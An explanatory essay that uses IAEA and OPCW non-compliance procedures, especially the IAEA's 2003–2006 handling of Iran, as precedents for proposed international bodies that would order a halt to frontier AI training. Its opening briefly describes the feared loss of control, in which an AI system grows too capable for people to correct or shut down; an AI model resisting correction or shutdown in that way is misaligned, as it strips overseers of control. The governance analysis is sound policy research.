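# IAEA and OPCW Non-Compliance Findings as Precedents for an AI Trigger Authority

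## What is an AI trigger authority, and who makes findings at the IAEA and the OPCW?

An AI trigger authority is a body whose finding triggers an action that states agreed on beforehand, in this case a halt to the training of frontier AI systems, the most capable models of their day. It exists only in proposals. These aim to prevent loss of control, in which an AI system becomes so capable that people can no longer correct it or shut it down. The proposals would have technical staff judge when that point is near, so that states can stop before reaching it.

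Two international organisations already employ technical staff whose conclusions can have serious consequences for a state. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that states comply with the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans those weapons. The IAEA reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006 and again in 2026, and OPCW investigators attributed chemical attacks to the Syrian air force. How states treated those findings is some of the best evidence of how they would treat an AI trigger authority.

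### Two proposals for halting AI training

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, first proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in Time magazine in 2024. Signatories would promise to halt unsafe training on their territory once AI safety institutes judge that loss of control is too close. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and assess their risks. Britain, the United States and Japan are among the states that have set one up, though Britain's now uses "Security" in its name instead of "Safety". When the full paper came out in March 2025, the Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* described a slightly wider trigger, under which a pause follows when the institutes determine that AI's risks, including loss of control, have become unacceptable.

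*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) turned the idea into a list of provisions. The institutes set a threshold of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Institutes or other public bodies test models above that threshold while the developer is still building them, with at least partial access to their inner workings. The institutes "should be convinced" that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. If they determine that it does, the states "should ensure its development is paused". The provisions leave a gap between these two tests, since an institute might not be convinced that a model is safe, yet not be ready to declare it dangerous.

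It is also a little unclear who can pause development. The paper's abstract gives a network of institutes the "authority to pause development", but the provisions leave ultimate responsibility for a pause with the states. The provisions also have no rule for resolving disagreements between the institutes of two countries. Such disagreements could be common because, as Scholefield and colleagues note, an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country. Institutes in other countries would then have to trust its results.

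The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has published two drafts that give an international agency the power to order a pause itself. The earlier one, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under Article IV, states would report large training runs to the agency in advance, and if monitoring turned up "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency could order a pause until it considered the run safe. The drafters call their text an illustrative example and say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

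*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) keeps the pause order in a fuller draft, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) again presents as one example of such an agreement. The draft measures training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs, and bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that, so the ban would have covered models that already existed when they wrote. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, US and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing before training starts. During a run, the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical staff under a Director-General, can order a pause of that run or of a whole class of runs.

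An Executive Council sits above the technical body. Its only initial members are the United States and China, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. Either country could therefore stop a run before it began or cancel a pause order already in effect.

### From a finding to enforcement

Four steps connect the facts of a case to a penalty, and different people usually take them. A *finding* is a conclusion about facts by a secretariat, the permanent staff of an international organisation, including its inspectors. For example, a secretariat might find that a state did not declare some of its nuclear material, or that a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder. A *determination* is a formal decision by a governing body, made up of states, that the facts amount to a breach of obligations. It gives the state the formal status of non-compliance. *Referral* is reporting the case to the UN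 Security Council. *Enforcement* is whatever states then do to make the offender comply or to punish it for not complying.

| Step | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Secretariat | Technical Secretariat |
| Determination | Board of Governors (35 states) | Executive Council (41 states), with the Conference of the States Parties above it |
| Referral | Board of Governors | Executive Council or Conference |
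| Enforcement | Security Council for binding sanctions; the Board can cut aid, the General Conference can suspend rights | Security Council for binding sanctions; the Conference can suspend rights and recommend collective measures |

The division between the top two rows is deliberate. *The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement* (Findlay, 2020) explains that states kept enforcement powers away from the secretariats because of the political sensitivities. The secretariat brings the evidence, and the governing body decides whether it shows non-compliance and what to do about it. Findlay compares the governing body's role to impeachment, where "the language is judicial but the proceedings are political". Neither organisation is a trigger authority, because an IAEA or OPCW finding only obliges states to look at a case, and what happens after that depends on votes.

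### The IAEA

Article XII.C of the IAEA's 1956 Statute sets out how the agency handles non-compliance. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, the head of the secretariat, who "shall thereupon transmit the report to the Board of Governors". The Board calls on the state to remedy at once any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred". It must also inform all member states, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council of the breach.

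The written rules leave very little discretion. The Director General may not withhold a report, and the Board "shall" refer a case once it has found non-compliance. Politics can affect whether and when the Board makes that finding, and the Iran case depended largely on this. The wording can also confuse modern readers because it makes inspectors responsible for "determining whether there is compliance" but leaves the formal finding to the Board. The order of events is still the one shown in the table.

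Article XII.C dates from 1956, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most of its cases now arise. Its drafters were thinking of states that received nuclear aid through the Agency, so the text refers throughout to the "recipient State". The 1968 treaty gave the IAEA the task of checking the nuclear material of states that had renounced nuclear weapons. Each of these states concludes a safeguards agreement with the Agency, under which it declares its nuclear material and lets inspectors check it. But the penalties in the Statute are still the ones designed for aid recipients. If a state does not correct a violation within a reasonable time, the Board may curtail assistance and ask for materials and equipment back. The General Conference, where all members sit, may suspend a persistent violator's rights by a two-thirds vote if the Board recommends it. Most of these penalties would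 have little effect on a state that built its programme without the Agency's help.

The Board has 35 members. The General Conference elects 22 of them for regional balance, and the outgoing Board designates the rest from the states most advanced in nuclear technology, so the big nuclear states always have a seat. Findlay finds it odd that India, Pakistan and Israel, which belong to the IAEA but never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, can sit on the Board and vote on whether another state has broken obligations they refused. Each member has one vote, and a simple majority of those present and voting can make a determination. That is 18 votes if all 35 members vote, 13 if only a quorum of 24 is present and all vote, and fewer if some of those 24 abstain.

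### The OPCW

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* sets up a similar structure with one more political layer. The Technical Secretariat conducts inspections. The Executive Council, made up of 41 states that the full membership elects for two-year terms, handles cases of non-compliance. The Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a vote, is above the Council.

A case can reach the Council through the Technical Secretariat or through a state. The Secretariat must tell the Council about any doubt or ambiguity about compliance that arises during routine verification and that it cannot resolve with the state concerned. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, a state can ask the Council to obtain clarification from another state, which has ten days to answer. MIRI's drafters borrowed this procedure and, according to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'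 *Article XI*, cut the deadline to five days because digital developments spread so quickly.

A state can also demand a challenge inspection, at any location on another member's territory and without delay. The Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of all its members, 31 of 41, vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote. In their final report, the inspectors present their factual findings and assess how much access they got. The Director-General sends the report to every member state, and the Council then considers "whether any non-compliance has occurred".

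The IAEA's secretariat can act more independently than the OPCW's at the start of a case. The IAEA's Director General can ask for a special inspection without going to the Board, whereas the OPCW's Director-General has to wait for a member state to demand the equivalent, a challenge inspection. Findlay adds that secretariats have informal ways to get an issue raised, which seems plausible for any organisation whose staff talk to delegations every day.

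Once the Council has a case, it consults the state involved and can ask it to fix the problem by a set date. It can take the matter to the Conference, and in cases of "particular gravity and urgency" it takes the matter directly to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. Under *Article XII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Conference can suspend a state's rights and privileges on the Council's recommendation and can recommend collective measures to the members. It must bring grave cases to the United Nations. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits the Convention with a "clear delineation" of responsibilities among these organs. That is right for findings but less so for referral, since the Council and the Conference can each refer a case to the United Nations and neither article defines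 "particular gravity".

Decisions are harder to pass in the OPCW Executive Council than in the IAEA Board. The Council decides matters of substance by two thirds of all its members, which is 28 votes. An abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against, so 14 states can block a determination without any of them openly opposing it. If the Conference cannot reach consensus, its chairman defers the vote for 24 hours to seek one, after which two thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

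Neither route was designed mainly to identify a culprit. Establishing that someone used chlorine in a town is a separate task from *attribution*, which means determining who used it. The OPCW's staff acquired a mandate for attribution only in 2018, for Syria. Their standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in criminal courts.

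### Independence and the veto

The Statute and the Convention partly protect the secretariats from pressure by forbidding staff to take instructions from any government and forbidding governments to try to influence staff. But the governing bodies choose the heads, and the Statute places the IAEA's Director General "under the authority of and subject to the control of the Board". The limits of this protection showed early at the OPCW, where member states forced out the Director-General, José Bustani, in 2002, a year into his second term. An international labour tribunal later ruled in his favour. Findlay leaves open whether the dismissal was political interference or a fair response to incompetence, but concludes that a secretariat must not lose the complete confidence of a major power.

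No state has a veto on the IAEA Board or the OPCW Executive Council. The United States, Russia or China can lose a vote, and a majority can rule against one of their allies or, in principle, against them. The accused state can defend itself before these bodies, which Findlay thinks makes it easier for outsiders to regard an adverse decision as fair.

In the Security Council, by contrast, any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block a substantive decision. The fifteen-member Council is the only international body that can impose legally binding sanctions on a state. It can do nothing, demand compliance, impose economic sanctions or, at the extreme, use force. Findlay observes that it also tends to return awkward cases to the secretariat with a request for more verification, sometimes just to buy time. A case can thus pass through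 finding, determination and referral and then stop because one permanent member is protecting the accused. The organisations' own penalties are a poor substitute. The Convention rules out expulsion from the OPCW, and the IAEA Statute goes no further than suspension. Findlay nevertheless mentions expulsion as the last resort, and calls it self-defeating because it frees the offender from further pressure.

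The AI proposals rearrange these steps. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a finding by the institutes directly obliges states to pause, without a council making a determination first. This makes the institutes almost purely a trigger authority, although the treaty still relies on each state to carry out the pause at home. States would also have to accept clear enforcement terms, which they have so far avoided. Findlay writes that they have preferred to leave enforcement vague in weapons treaties "lest they themselves become a target".

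Scher and colleagues propose a political check that comes after the technical body has ordered a pause. The pause stands unless a member of the Executive Council vetoes it. They write that the council emulates the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the veto is a crucial difference and makes the council more like the UN Security Council. A state that objects to a determination on the Board needs a majority to defeat it, whereas a single council member can block a pause. The council has two members, and most frontier training takes place in their countries, so the state that vetoes a pause will often be the one hosting the training run.

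### How states respond to a finding

States can *accept* a finding by acting on it, *dilute* it by delaying, narrowing or softening its consequences, or *attack* it by disputing the finding, the method behind it or the body's right to make it. Suppose inspectors report that a state kept ten kilograms of undeclared uranium at a military base. A neighbour accepts the finding if it votes for a determination of non-compliance and stops selling reactor parts to the accused state. An ally dilutes it if it agrees that the uranium was there but calls this a bookkeeping error and proposes six more months of talks before any vote. The accused state attacks it if it claims that the agency's laboratory contaminated the samples and that inspectors had no right to enter a military base.

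A single government can move between these positions, and governments on the same board will usually split among them. According to Findlay, accused states "invariably attack the credibility of the secretariat". Accusers sometimes do too. When Hans Blix headed the IAEA, Iraq criticized him for being too hard on it, and the United States criticized him for being too soft.

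## How did the IAEA come to report Iran to the Security Council in 2006?

The IAEA's secretariat took about 15 months to establish that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. The Board of Governors took another 22 months to call this non-compliance, and four more to report Iran to the Security Council. The legal case barely changed in those last two years, since the Board based its September 2005 finding on a report from November 2003. The timing depended mostly on negotiations between Iran and three European governments, and on what Russia and China would accept.

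### From Natanz to the first list of failures

Nakamura and du Preez, in *Iran and the IAEA*, trace the case to August 2002, when an Iranian dissident organisation disclosed two secret nuclear sites. At Natanz, Iran was building plants to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of the isotope uranium-235. Enrichment centrifuges can make low enriched uranium for power reactors or highly enriched uranium for bombs. At Arak, Iran was building a plant to make heavy water for a type of reactor that can produce plutonium, the other bomb material.

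Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, asked Iran about both sites that September. Iran agreed to a visit in the autumn, but it did not take place until February 2003. At Natanz he saw a nearly complete pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and the building site of a commercial plant for more than 50,000.

Building these plants in secret was not clearly a breach. ElBaradei set out the rules on 6 June 2003 in his first full report to the Board, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). (Almost every later IAEA report and resolution on Iran has the same title, so they can be told apart only by date and document number.) Safeguards agreements do not cover heavy water plants. Until February 2003, Iran's arrangements with the agency required it to provide design information for a new enrichment plant only 180 days before nuclear material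 entered it, and Natanz still held no nuclear material.

The breaches that ElBaradei did report were older and looked minor. In 1991 Iran had imported about 1,800 kilograms of natural uranium without telling the agency. The supplier, which Nakamura and du Preez identify as China, confirmed the shipment only after the agency asked repeatedly. Iran replied that the amount was below a threshold of one "effective kilogram", a unit in which natural uranium counts for a tiny fraction of its weight. The inspectors rejected this argument because the threshold only determined which imports a state had to announce in advance. ElBaradei listed five failures, covering the import, the later work with the material, the places where Iran had kept it, and late information about other facilities and waste stores. The Board expressed concern and urged Iran to correct the failures.

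Much of what followed came from small physical discrepancies. In March 2003 inspectors noticed that a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, was lighter than Iran had declared. Iran said that 1.9 kilograms had escaped through leaking valves. The inspectors also wanted to visit the Kalaye Electric Company, a Tehran workshop that had made centrifuge parts but where Iran denied using any nuclear material. Iran refused, then opened part of the workshop in March and the rest in May, and let inspectors take samples in August. The samples contained particles of low and highly enriched uranium that matched nothing in Iran's declared stocks. In October Iran admitted that it had used the missing gas to test centrifuges at the workshop, and that its authorities had told the story of the leak to hide this.

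The same thing happened with uranium conversion, the chemical processing that comes before enrichment. Iran denied making uranium tetrafluoride, an intermediate compound, until the agency found traces of it in Iran's waste. These admissions are strong evidence for the finding because Iran confirmed the facts itself and could hardly attribute them to laboratory error.

### What the inspectors found by November 2003

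According to Scoop's *U.S. Urges IAEA resolution on Iran's nuke program*, the American ambassador, Kenneth Brill, told the Board in September 2003 that the established facts justified an immediate finding of non-compliance. He agreed to wait because other members wanted to give Iran "a last chance". The Board's resolution of 12 September gave Iran until the end of October to fix its failures and co-operate fully.

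On 21 October, Iran agreed in Tehran with the foreign ministers of France, Germany and the United Kingdom, often called the E3, to voluntarily suspend enrichment, disclose its past activities and sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors much wider access than a standard safeguards agreement. In return, the ministers said Iran could expect easier access to modern technology once it had resolved international concerns.

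In a letter of the same date, Iran also told the agency that it had run a laser enrichment programme using 30 kilograms of undeclared uranium metal. It said it had irradiated seven kilograms of uranium oxide in a research reactor between 1988 and 1992 and extracted a small amount of plutonium from part of it.

ElBaradei put all this before the Board in the IAEA's report of 10 November 2003 (GOV/2003/75), on which the later determination rests. Iran had been developing centrifuge enrichment for 18 years and laser enrichment for 12. It had failed to report the centrifuge tests, the import and use of the uranium metal, a series of conversion experiments, and the irradiation work that yielded plutonium. It had also given no design information on the facilities where it did this work. ElBaradei listed separately that Iran had on many occasions failed to co-operate with safeguards "through concealment",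 which made it much harder to attribute the other failures to poor bookkeeping. He wrote that most of the breaches involved limited quantities of material, but that they concerned the most sensitive parts of the fuel cycle.

The report describes "failures" and "breaches" but never uses the word "non-compliance". A breach is hard to distinguish from non-compliance in ordinary English, but the Statute obliges the Board to refer a case of "non-compliance", so by avoiding the word the secretariat left that step to the Board. Iran later argued that the inspectors had never reported non-compliance, though *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* says it is irrelevant whether a secretariat report uses the word.

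ElBaradei wrote that there was "no evidence" to date that the undeclared material and activities "were related to a nuclear weapons programme", but that, given Iran's record of concealment, the agency would need time before it could conclude that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful. Washington called the "no evidence" statement "simply impossible to believe", according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

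The Board did not need to settle this dispute to determine non-compliance, because a state breaks its safeguards agreement by failing to declare nuclear material, whatever it wants the material for. But the sentence about the lack of evidence made it easier for governments that did not want a confrontation to argue for waiting.

### Why the Board made no determination in 2003

The Board met on 20 November, a month after the Tehran agreement. The E3 did not want to lose the agreement they had just negotiated, and they argued that Iran would stop co-operating if the Board pressed it too hard. *IAEA Resolution on Iran's Nuclear Programme* (Persbo, 2003) reports that Iran had also hinted that it might leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By 21 November the members were deadlocked, and the Board went into a four-day recess, which Persbo calls unprecedented.

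The IAEA Board adopted a compromise resolution, GOV/2003/81, without a vote on 26 November 2003. In it, the Board strongly deplored Iran's "past failures and breaches" and welcomed its offer of co-operation, but made no finding of non-compliance.

In exchange, the United States got one paragraph, which American officials called a trigger. Under it, the Board would meet immediately and consider all its options if "any further serious Iranian failures" came to light. The Washington Times (2003) reported that the officials insisted on the paragraph because they thought Iran might soon get caught again.

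This could only trigger a meeting. Persbo pointed out that nobody had settled who would judge whether a failure was serious. ElBaradei suggested that a small piece of equipment probably would not count, while a laboratory doing nuclear work would, but his view did not bind the members. Persbo worried that a state might declare a serious failure based on its own intelligence and so bypass the inspectors. The AI treaty drafts are clearer about who judges, though MIRI's "worrisome" capabilities are no easier to define than "serious" failures.

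Each side then claimed that the resolution supported it. Brill said the Board had "acknowledged Iran's past behavior as non-compliance", while an Iranian spokesman said the resolution had proved Iran's truthfulness, according to PBS NewsHour's *IAEA Censures Iran for Secret Nuclear Efforts* (2003). The text supports neither claim. The members accepted the inspectors' facts but postponed the consequences, which is a clear case of diluting a finding.

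It is harder to say whether the dilution was a mistake. Article XII.C makes no exception for promising negotiations, and the Board already had the facts. But Iran signed the Additional Protocol in December 2003 and began to apply it before ratification, which gave inspectors access that they might have lost after a referral. The delay later weakened the Europeans' position, because when the Board acted on the November 2003 report, Iran could fairly say that the breaches were the same as before and that only its relations with Europe had got worse.

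### What changed in August 2005

The Tehran agreement broke down in June 2004, when Iran announced that it would resume making centrifuges, according to Langenbach, an analyst at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The E3 negotiated a replacement, the Paris Agreement of November 2004, under which Iran suspended all enrichment-related work while talks continued. The Europeans wanted Iran to eventually give up enrichment, but Iran insisted on a right to it under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which protects peaceful nuclear energy. The Board passed four more resolutions on Iran in 2004, none of which found it in non-compliance.

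On 1 August 2005, four days before it was due to receive the E3's long-term offer, Iran told the IAEA that it would restart its uranium conversion plant at Isfahan. By 10 August it had begun feeding uranium concentrate into the plant and removed the agency's seals. Iran complained of "prolonged and fruitless negotiations" and argued that the Paris Agreement did not cover conversion because conversion was not enrichment. The E3 thought the agreement covered conversion, and had warned on 2 August that a restart would end the talks.

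None of this breached the safeguards agreement. The IAEA Board's resolution of 11 August 2005 urged Iran to suspend the work again on a "voluntary, non-legally binding basis". The agency was still monitoring the plant, as the Russian foreign ministry stressed in Iran Watch's *Press Release Concerning IAEA Report on Iranian Nuclear Program* (2005). But the restart removed the Europeans' reason for holding back, and the three governments that had kept the Board from making a finding of non-compliance in 2003 now drafted one.

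The inspectors' newest evidence was more mixed. In his report of 2 September, ElBaradei noted that Iran had made good progress in correcting its breaches. Laboratory results tended to support Iran's claim that most of the highly enriched particles had arrived on imported equipment. But he still could not explain all the contamination, verify the history of the centrifuge programme or rule out undeclared activities.

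In *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*, ElBaradei said that Iran was giving timely access to its nuclear material and facilities, as its agreements required. But he called Iran a "special verification case" that needed extra openness because of its past. This openness went beyond what inspectors could demand by right. He had also told the Board that inspectors had limited legal authority to look for weapons work that involved no nuclear material.

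### The determination of 24 September 2005

The Board made three separate decisions in the IAEA resolution of 24 September 2005, numbered GOV/2005/77, and it is easy to run them together.

In paragraph 1, the Board found that Iran's many failures and breaches, "as detailed in GOV/2003/75", constituted "non compliance in the context of Article XII.C". The Board based this determination on that November 2003 report and cited nothing Iran had done since.

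In paragraph 2 the Board found that the history of concealment, the nature of the activities and the resulting lack of confidence in Iran's peaceful purposes had raised "questions that are within the competence of the Security Council". This wording comes from a different part of the Statute, Article III.B.4, under which the Agency notifies the Security Council of such questions. The article concerns international peace and security, so it can cover a state's possible intentions as well as its past breaches. Either paragraph would have been enough to bring in the Security Council.

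In paragraph 3, the Board said it would later address "the timing and content of the report required under Article XII.C", and of the notification, but it set no date. By calling the report "required", the members accepted that they had to report Iran, but they claimed the right to choose when. The Statute sets no deadline for the report, so the Board could find Iran in non-compliance and put off reporting it to the Security Council, the main consequence of that finding.

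The Board raised Iran's refusal to suspend enrichment and to ratify the Additional Protocol in the resolution's preamble and in a list of steps it urged Iran to take, not as grounds for declaring Iran in breach. Iran was free to refuse both steps, and the preamble describes the suspension as voluntary and not legally binding. Some summaries wrongly give these refusals as the grounds. Security Council Report (2006), an organisation that publishes briefings on the Council's work, described the failures as "essentially Iran's refusal to suspend all enrichment related activities" and to ratify the Protocol.

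The mistake is understandable because the restart at Isfahan was the reason for the vote, though not its legal ground. The sponsors also blurred the two. In the UK Foreign Office's *U.K. Foreign Secretary Jack Straw Welcomes IAEA Board Resolution* (2005), Straw said that ElBaradei's latest report and Iran's failure to keep to confidence-building measures "made such a determination inevitable". In *Press Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei on Iran*, ElBaradei (2005) cited slow co-operation and too few confidence-building measures when explaining the message to Iran. Neither statement makes clear that the violations in question dated from 2003 and earlier.

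### The end of consensus

The resolution passed by 22 votes to 1, with Venezuela opposed and 12 countries abstaining. The IAEA vote tally (2005) lists the abstainers as Algeria, Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Russia, South Africa, Sri Lanka, Tunisia, Vietnam and Yemen. The votes were officially confidential, but the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on Iran's 'non compliance' with NPT safeguards* (2005) gives the same list, based on leaked reports.

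The Board had passed its earlier resolutions on Iran by consensus, and Langenbach writes that it had resorted to a vote only twice in the previous two decades. Iran's chief delegate cited the divided vote as a failure of American efforts to win universal support. But fifteen of the 35 members belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries that includes Iran. Of those fifteen, only Venezuela voted against the resolution.

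The result also depended on the voting rule. The 12 abstentions on the IAEA Board did not affect it. Under the OPCW Executive Council's two-thirds rule, the determination would have needed 24 of 35 votes and would have fallen two short.

Iran's foreign minister immediately called the decision "illegal, illogical and politically motivated", as Langenbach reports, and by 19 October Iran had banned imports from several of the countries that had voted for it. Iran's foreign ministry threatened to end the country's voluntary measures, including its application of the Additional Protocol, if the Board insisted on carrying out the resolution. Iran had admitted most of the inspectors' facts two years earlier and no longer disputed them.

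### India's vote

India's vote caused the most argument. Iran had counted on India's help against the European text, but India voted for the text, which found Iran in non-compliance. In the Indian Embassy's *Explanation of Vote on Draft Resolution on the Iran Nuclear Issue* (2005), the government said that this finding was "not justified", since Iran had made good progress in correcting its breaches. It also did not think that the situation threatened international peace. It said it voted yes because the sponsors had agreed to postpone the referral and allow more time for diplomacy.

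Critics attributed India's vote to US pressure. In July 2005 the United States had agreed to civil nuclear co-operation with India, and Congress still had to approve the deal. The Communist Party of India (Marxist), whose support the governing coalition relied on, said that the government had "caved in to US pressure", according to Arab News' *India Claims to Have Averted Major Confrontation Over Iran*. Foreign Policy In Focus' *India and the Iran Vote in the IAEA* called it "a safe guess" that support on Iran was a condition of the deal, but the claim has no document behind it.

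Stephen Rademaker, a senior US State Department official for non-proliferation until late 2006, gave better evidence in a talk in New Delhi in February 2007. India had voted against Iran in September 2005 and February 2006. "I am the first person to admit that the votes were coerced," he said, as quoted in IRNA's *India's anti-Iran votes were coerced, says former US official* (2007). He said that congressional hearings on the US-India nuclear deal had played a key role, and that India's votes had paved the way for Congress to approve the deal.

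IRNA, an Iranian news agency, had every reason to publicise Rademaker's remark, but it was repeating a report in The Hindu, an Indian daily. Rademaker was in a good position to know because he had taken part in the nuclear negotiations with India. He had also joined a lobbying firm that counted the Indian government among its clients, and that government is unlikely to have welcomed the remark. However, he was urging India to put more pressure on Iran, and showing that American pressure had worked before helped his argument.

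India's government denied that it had voted under US pressure. Ronan Sen, its ambassador in Washington, said in Rediff's *Iran vote not under US pressure* (2005) that the fear of seeming to give in had been "a huge stumbling block" and that India would have voted the same way regardless. *India and the Iranian Nuclear Standoff*, from the Indian think tank IDSA, also defended the vote as consistent with India's stated policy.

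The evidence for American pressure on India is strong. It is less certain that the pressure decided India's vote, because India also got the postponement it had asked for, which may have been another reason for its vote. The resolution would have passed 21 to 1 without India, so the value of its support was political. Nicholas Burns, a senior US diplomat, said that India's vote had damaged Iran's attempt to present the dispute as one between developed and developing countries, according to Rediff.

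### Russia, China and the referral of February 2006

Russia and China mattered more than India because each could veto any Security Council action. The first European draft in September included an immediate referral. Langenbach writes that the sponsors removed it because some members wanted more time, and that Russia and China in particular argued for keeping the case inside the IAEA. Both abstained when the Board voted. In Iran Watch's *Press Release Regarding Adoption by IAEA Board of Governors of Resolution* (2005), the Russian foreign ministry complained of "ambiguous assessments" in the text and proposed working out a joint programme before the Board's November meeting.

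The Board did not refer the case in November either, and Russia used the time to promote its own plan. Iran would become part-owner of an enrichment plant in Russia, which would enrich uranium that Iran had converted. Kerr, in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, writes that the United States and the Europeans backed this diplomacy largely to win Russian and Chinese support for reporting Iran to the Security Council. Their backing gave Russia a leading role in the negotiations. Russia also had business to protect, since it was building Iran's power reactors at Bushehr under a deal that Persbo, writing in 2003, put at possibly a billion dollars. This probably made Russia more patient, though its officials talked about principle. China gained less for itself. It kept the dispute away from the Security Council for a few more months, as it had said it preferred, and left most of the diplomacy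 to Russia.

Iran's actions in January 2006 made waiting harder to justify. On 3 January it told the IAEA that it would resume centrifuge research and development, and about a week later it removed the seals at Natanz and two other sites while inspectors watched. On 12 January the E3 said the talks had reached an impasse and called for a special meeting of the Board.

New evidence was also arriving. Late that month a team under Olli Heinonen, the agency's head of safeguards, questioned Iranian officials about the "Green Salt Project", an alleged small conversion programme whose existence Iran denied. Heinonen's report of 31 January came more than two years after ElBaradei's statement about "no evidence". Kerr writes that the report discussed specific evidence of a possible weapons dimension.

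On 30 January, a day before Heinonen's report, the five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany agreed that the IAEA Board should have Iran's case reported to the Council. In return, the Council would wait until after the Board's regular meeting in March "before deciding to take action". Russia and China had traded their votes for another delay, and they still held their vetoes. The Western governments gained both countries' support for the report. If the Board had reported Iran in September over Russian and Chinese objections, the Council might not have acted.

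On 4 February the Board adopted resolution GOV/2006/14 by 27 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against. Neither Cuba nor Syria had been on the Board in September, so the opposition grew partly because the membership had changed. Russia and China voted in favour, and this time the majority would have met even the OPCW's two-thirds rule.

The Board listed steps that it considered necessary for confidence in Iran's programme. Among other things, Iran was to fully suspend enrichment again, reconsider its heavy water reactor, and ratify the Additional Protocol and apply it until then. The Board asked Director General ElBaradei to report to the Security Council that "these steps are required" of Iran, and to send the Council the agency's reports and resolutions on the case, including any resolution from the March meeting.

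Iran's safeguards agreement did not require these steps, as Langenbach had pointed out about the similar list in September. The Security Council therefore received both a demand for measures that had so far been voluntary and a file showing that Iran had broken binding rules. Governments could stress either one. Bush (2006) said in *Statement on the International Atomic Energy Agency Board of Governors Vote* that the Council would now address the finding of "many failures and breaches", the basis of the September determination.

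ElBaradei had no say in whether to send the file. He wrote to the United Nations the same day, and the Secretary-General passed his letter to the Security Council on 6 February, as the United Nations' *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General* (2006) records. The dossier is more than 200 pages long and begins with Heinonen's brief of 31 January.

Two days before the vote, Iran warned the Board that it would end its voluntary co-operation. Within days of the vote, it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and asked the IAEA to remove all seals and cameras that the safeguards agreement did not require. Iran fed uranium hexafluoride into a single centrifuge on 11 February, and the agency removed the seals and cameras the next day. The Europeans had correctly predicted in 2003 that inspectors would lose access if Iran was put under pressure. Their patience was meant to preserve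 Iran's suspension, but Iran had already ended it.

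## Was Iran judged by the same standard as other states?

When the Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, it had no written standard for how serious a breach must be to count. The IAEA Statute attaches grave consequences to non-compliance but never defines the word, and safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty do not use it. *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay 2015) points out that the agency's own glossary, which has no legal force, defines non-compliance as a "violation by a State of a safeguards agreement". That definition is circular and gives no guidance on small violations.

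### The missing definition

The IAEA's safeguards department settles most irregularities directly with the state and takes the serious ones to the Director General, who decides what the Board needs to hear. Read literally, Article XII.C of the Statute could put a state before the Security Council for filing an accounting report two weeks late, but nobody applies it that way. The department's working label for records that do not match is "discrepancy". Something more worrying, such as a broken seal or a refusal to admit inspectors, is an "anomaly", but the department has no rule for when an anomaly becomes non-compliance.

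A rule based on quantity would not have worked well. North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006, but the first mismatch between what it declared and what inspectors found had been 60 grams of nuclear material, less than the 100 grams that the department normally treated as a discrepancy. Heinonen, then an inspector, wanted to tell the Director General anyway, because North Korea's behaviour made him suspect that there was more. After considerable debate, the staff did so.

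Safeguards agreements add a second route to the Security Council. Under paragraph 19 of the standard agreement, the Board "may" report a state if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that the state has diverted no nuclear material to weapons, whereas under the Statute it "shall" report non-compliance. John Carlson, who headed Australia's safeguards office, suggests in *Defining Noncompliance* reading the Statute as the rule for clear breaches and paragraph 19 as the rule for unclear ones.

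Carlson infers from the Statute's concern with international peace that non-compliance must mean a breach with "actual or potential proliferation significance", one that could bring a state closer to a bomb. He proposes that the Board ask whether the state produced weapons-usable material, whether it planned to scale up, whether its breaches formed a pattern and whether it obstructed inspectors. VCDNP's *IAEA Safeguards, Diversion and Non-Compliance* summarises a later paper in which he defines non-compliance as violating a provision essential to the agreement's purpose. These tests are sensible, but applying the terms "significance" and "essential" requires about as much judgement as applying "non-compliance".

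Australia suggested guidelines in 2004, but the Board had adopted none by 2015. Findlay doubts that they would help much, since the cases people argue about are the ambiguous ones. This may be right, but without any guidelines the Board cannot easily show that it treated two states alike. AI safety institutes would have the same problem with "unacceptable" risk, one of the triggers in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

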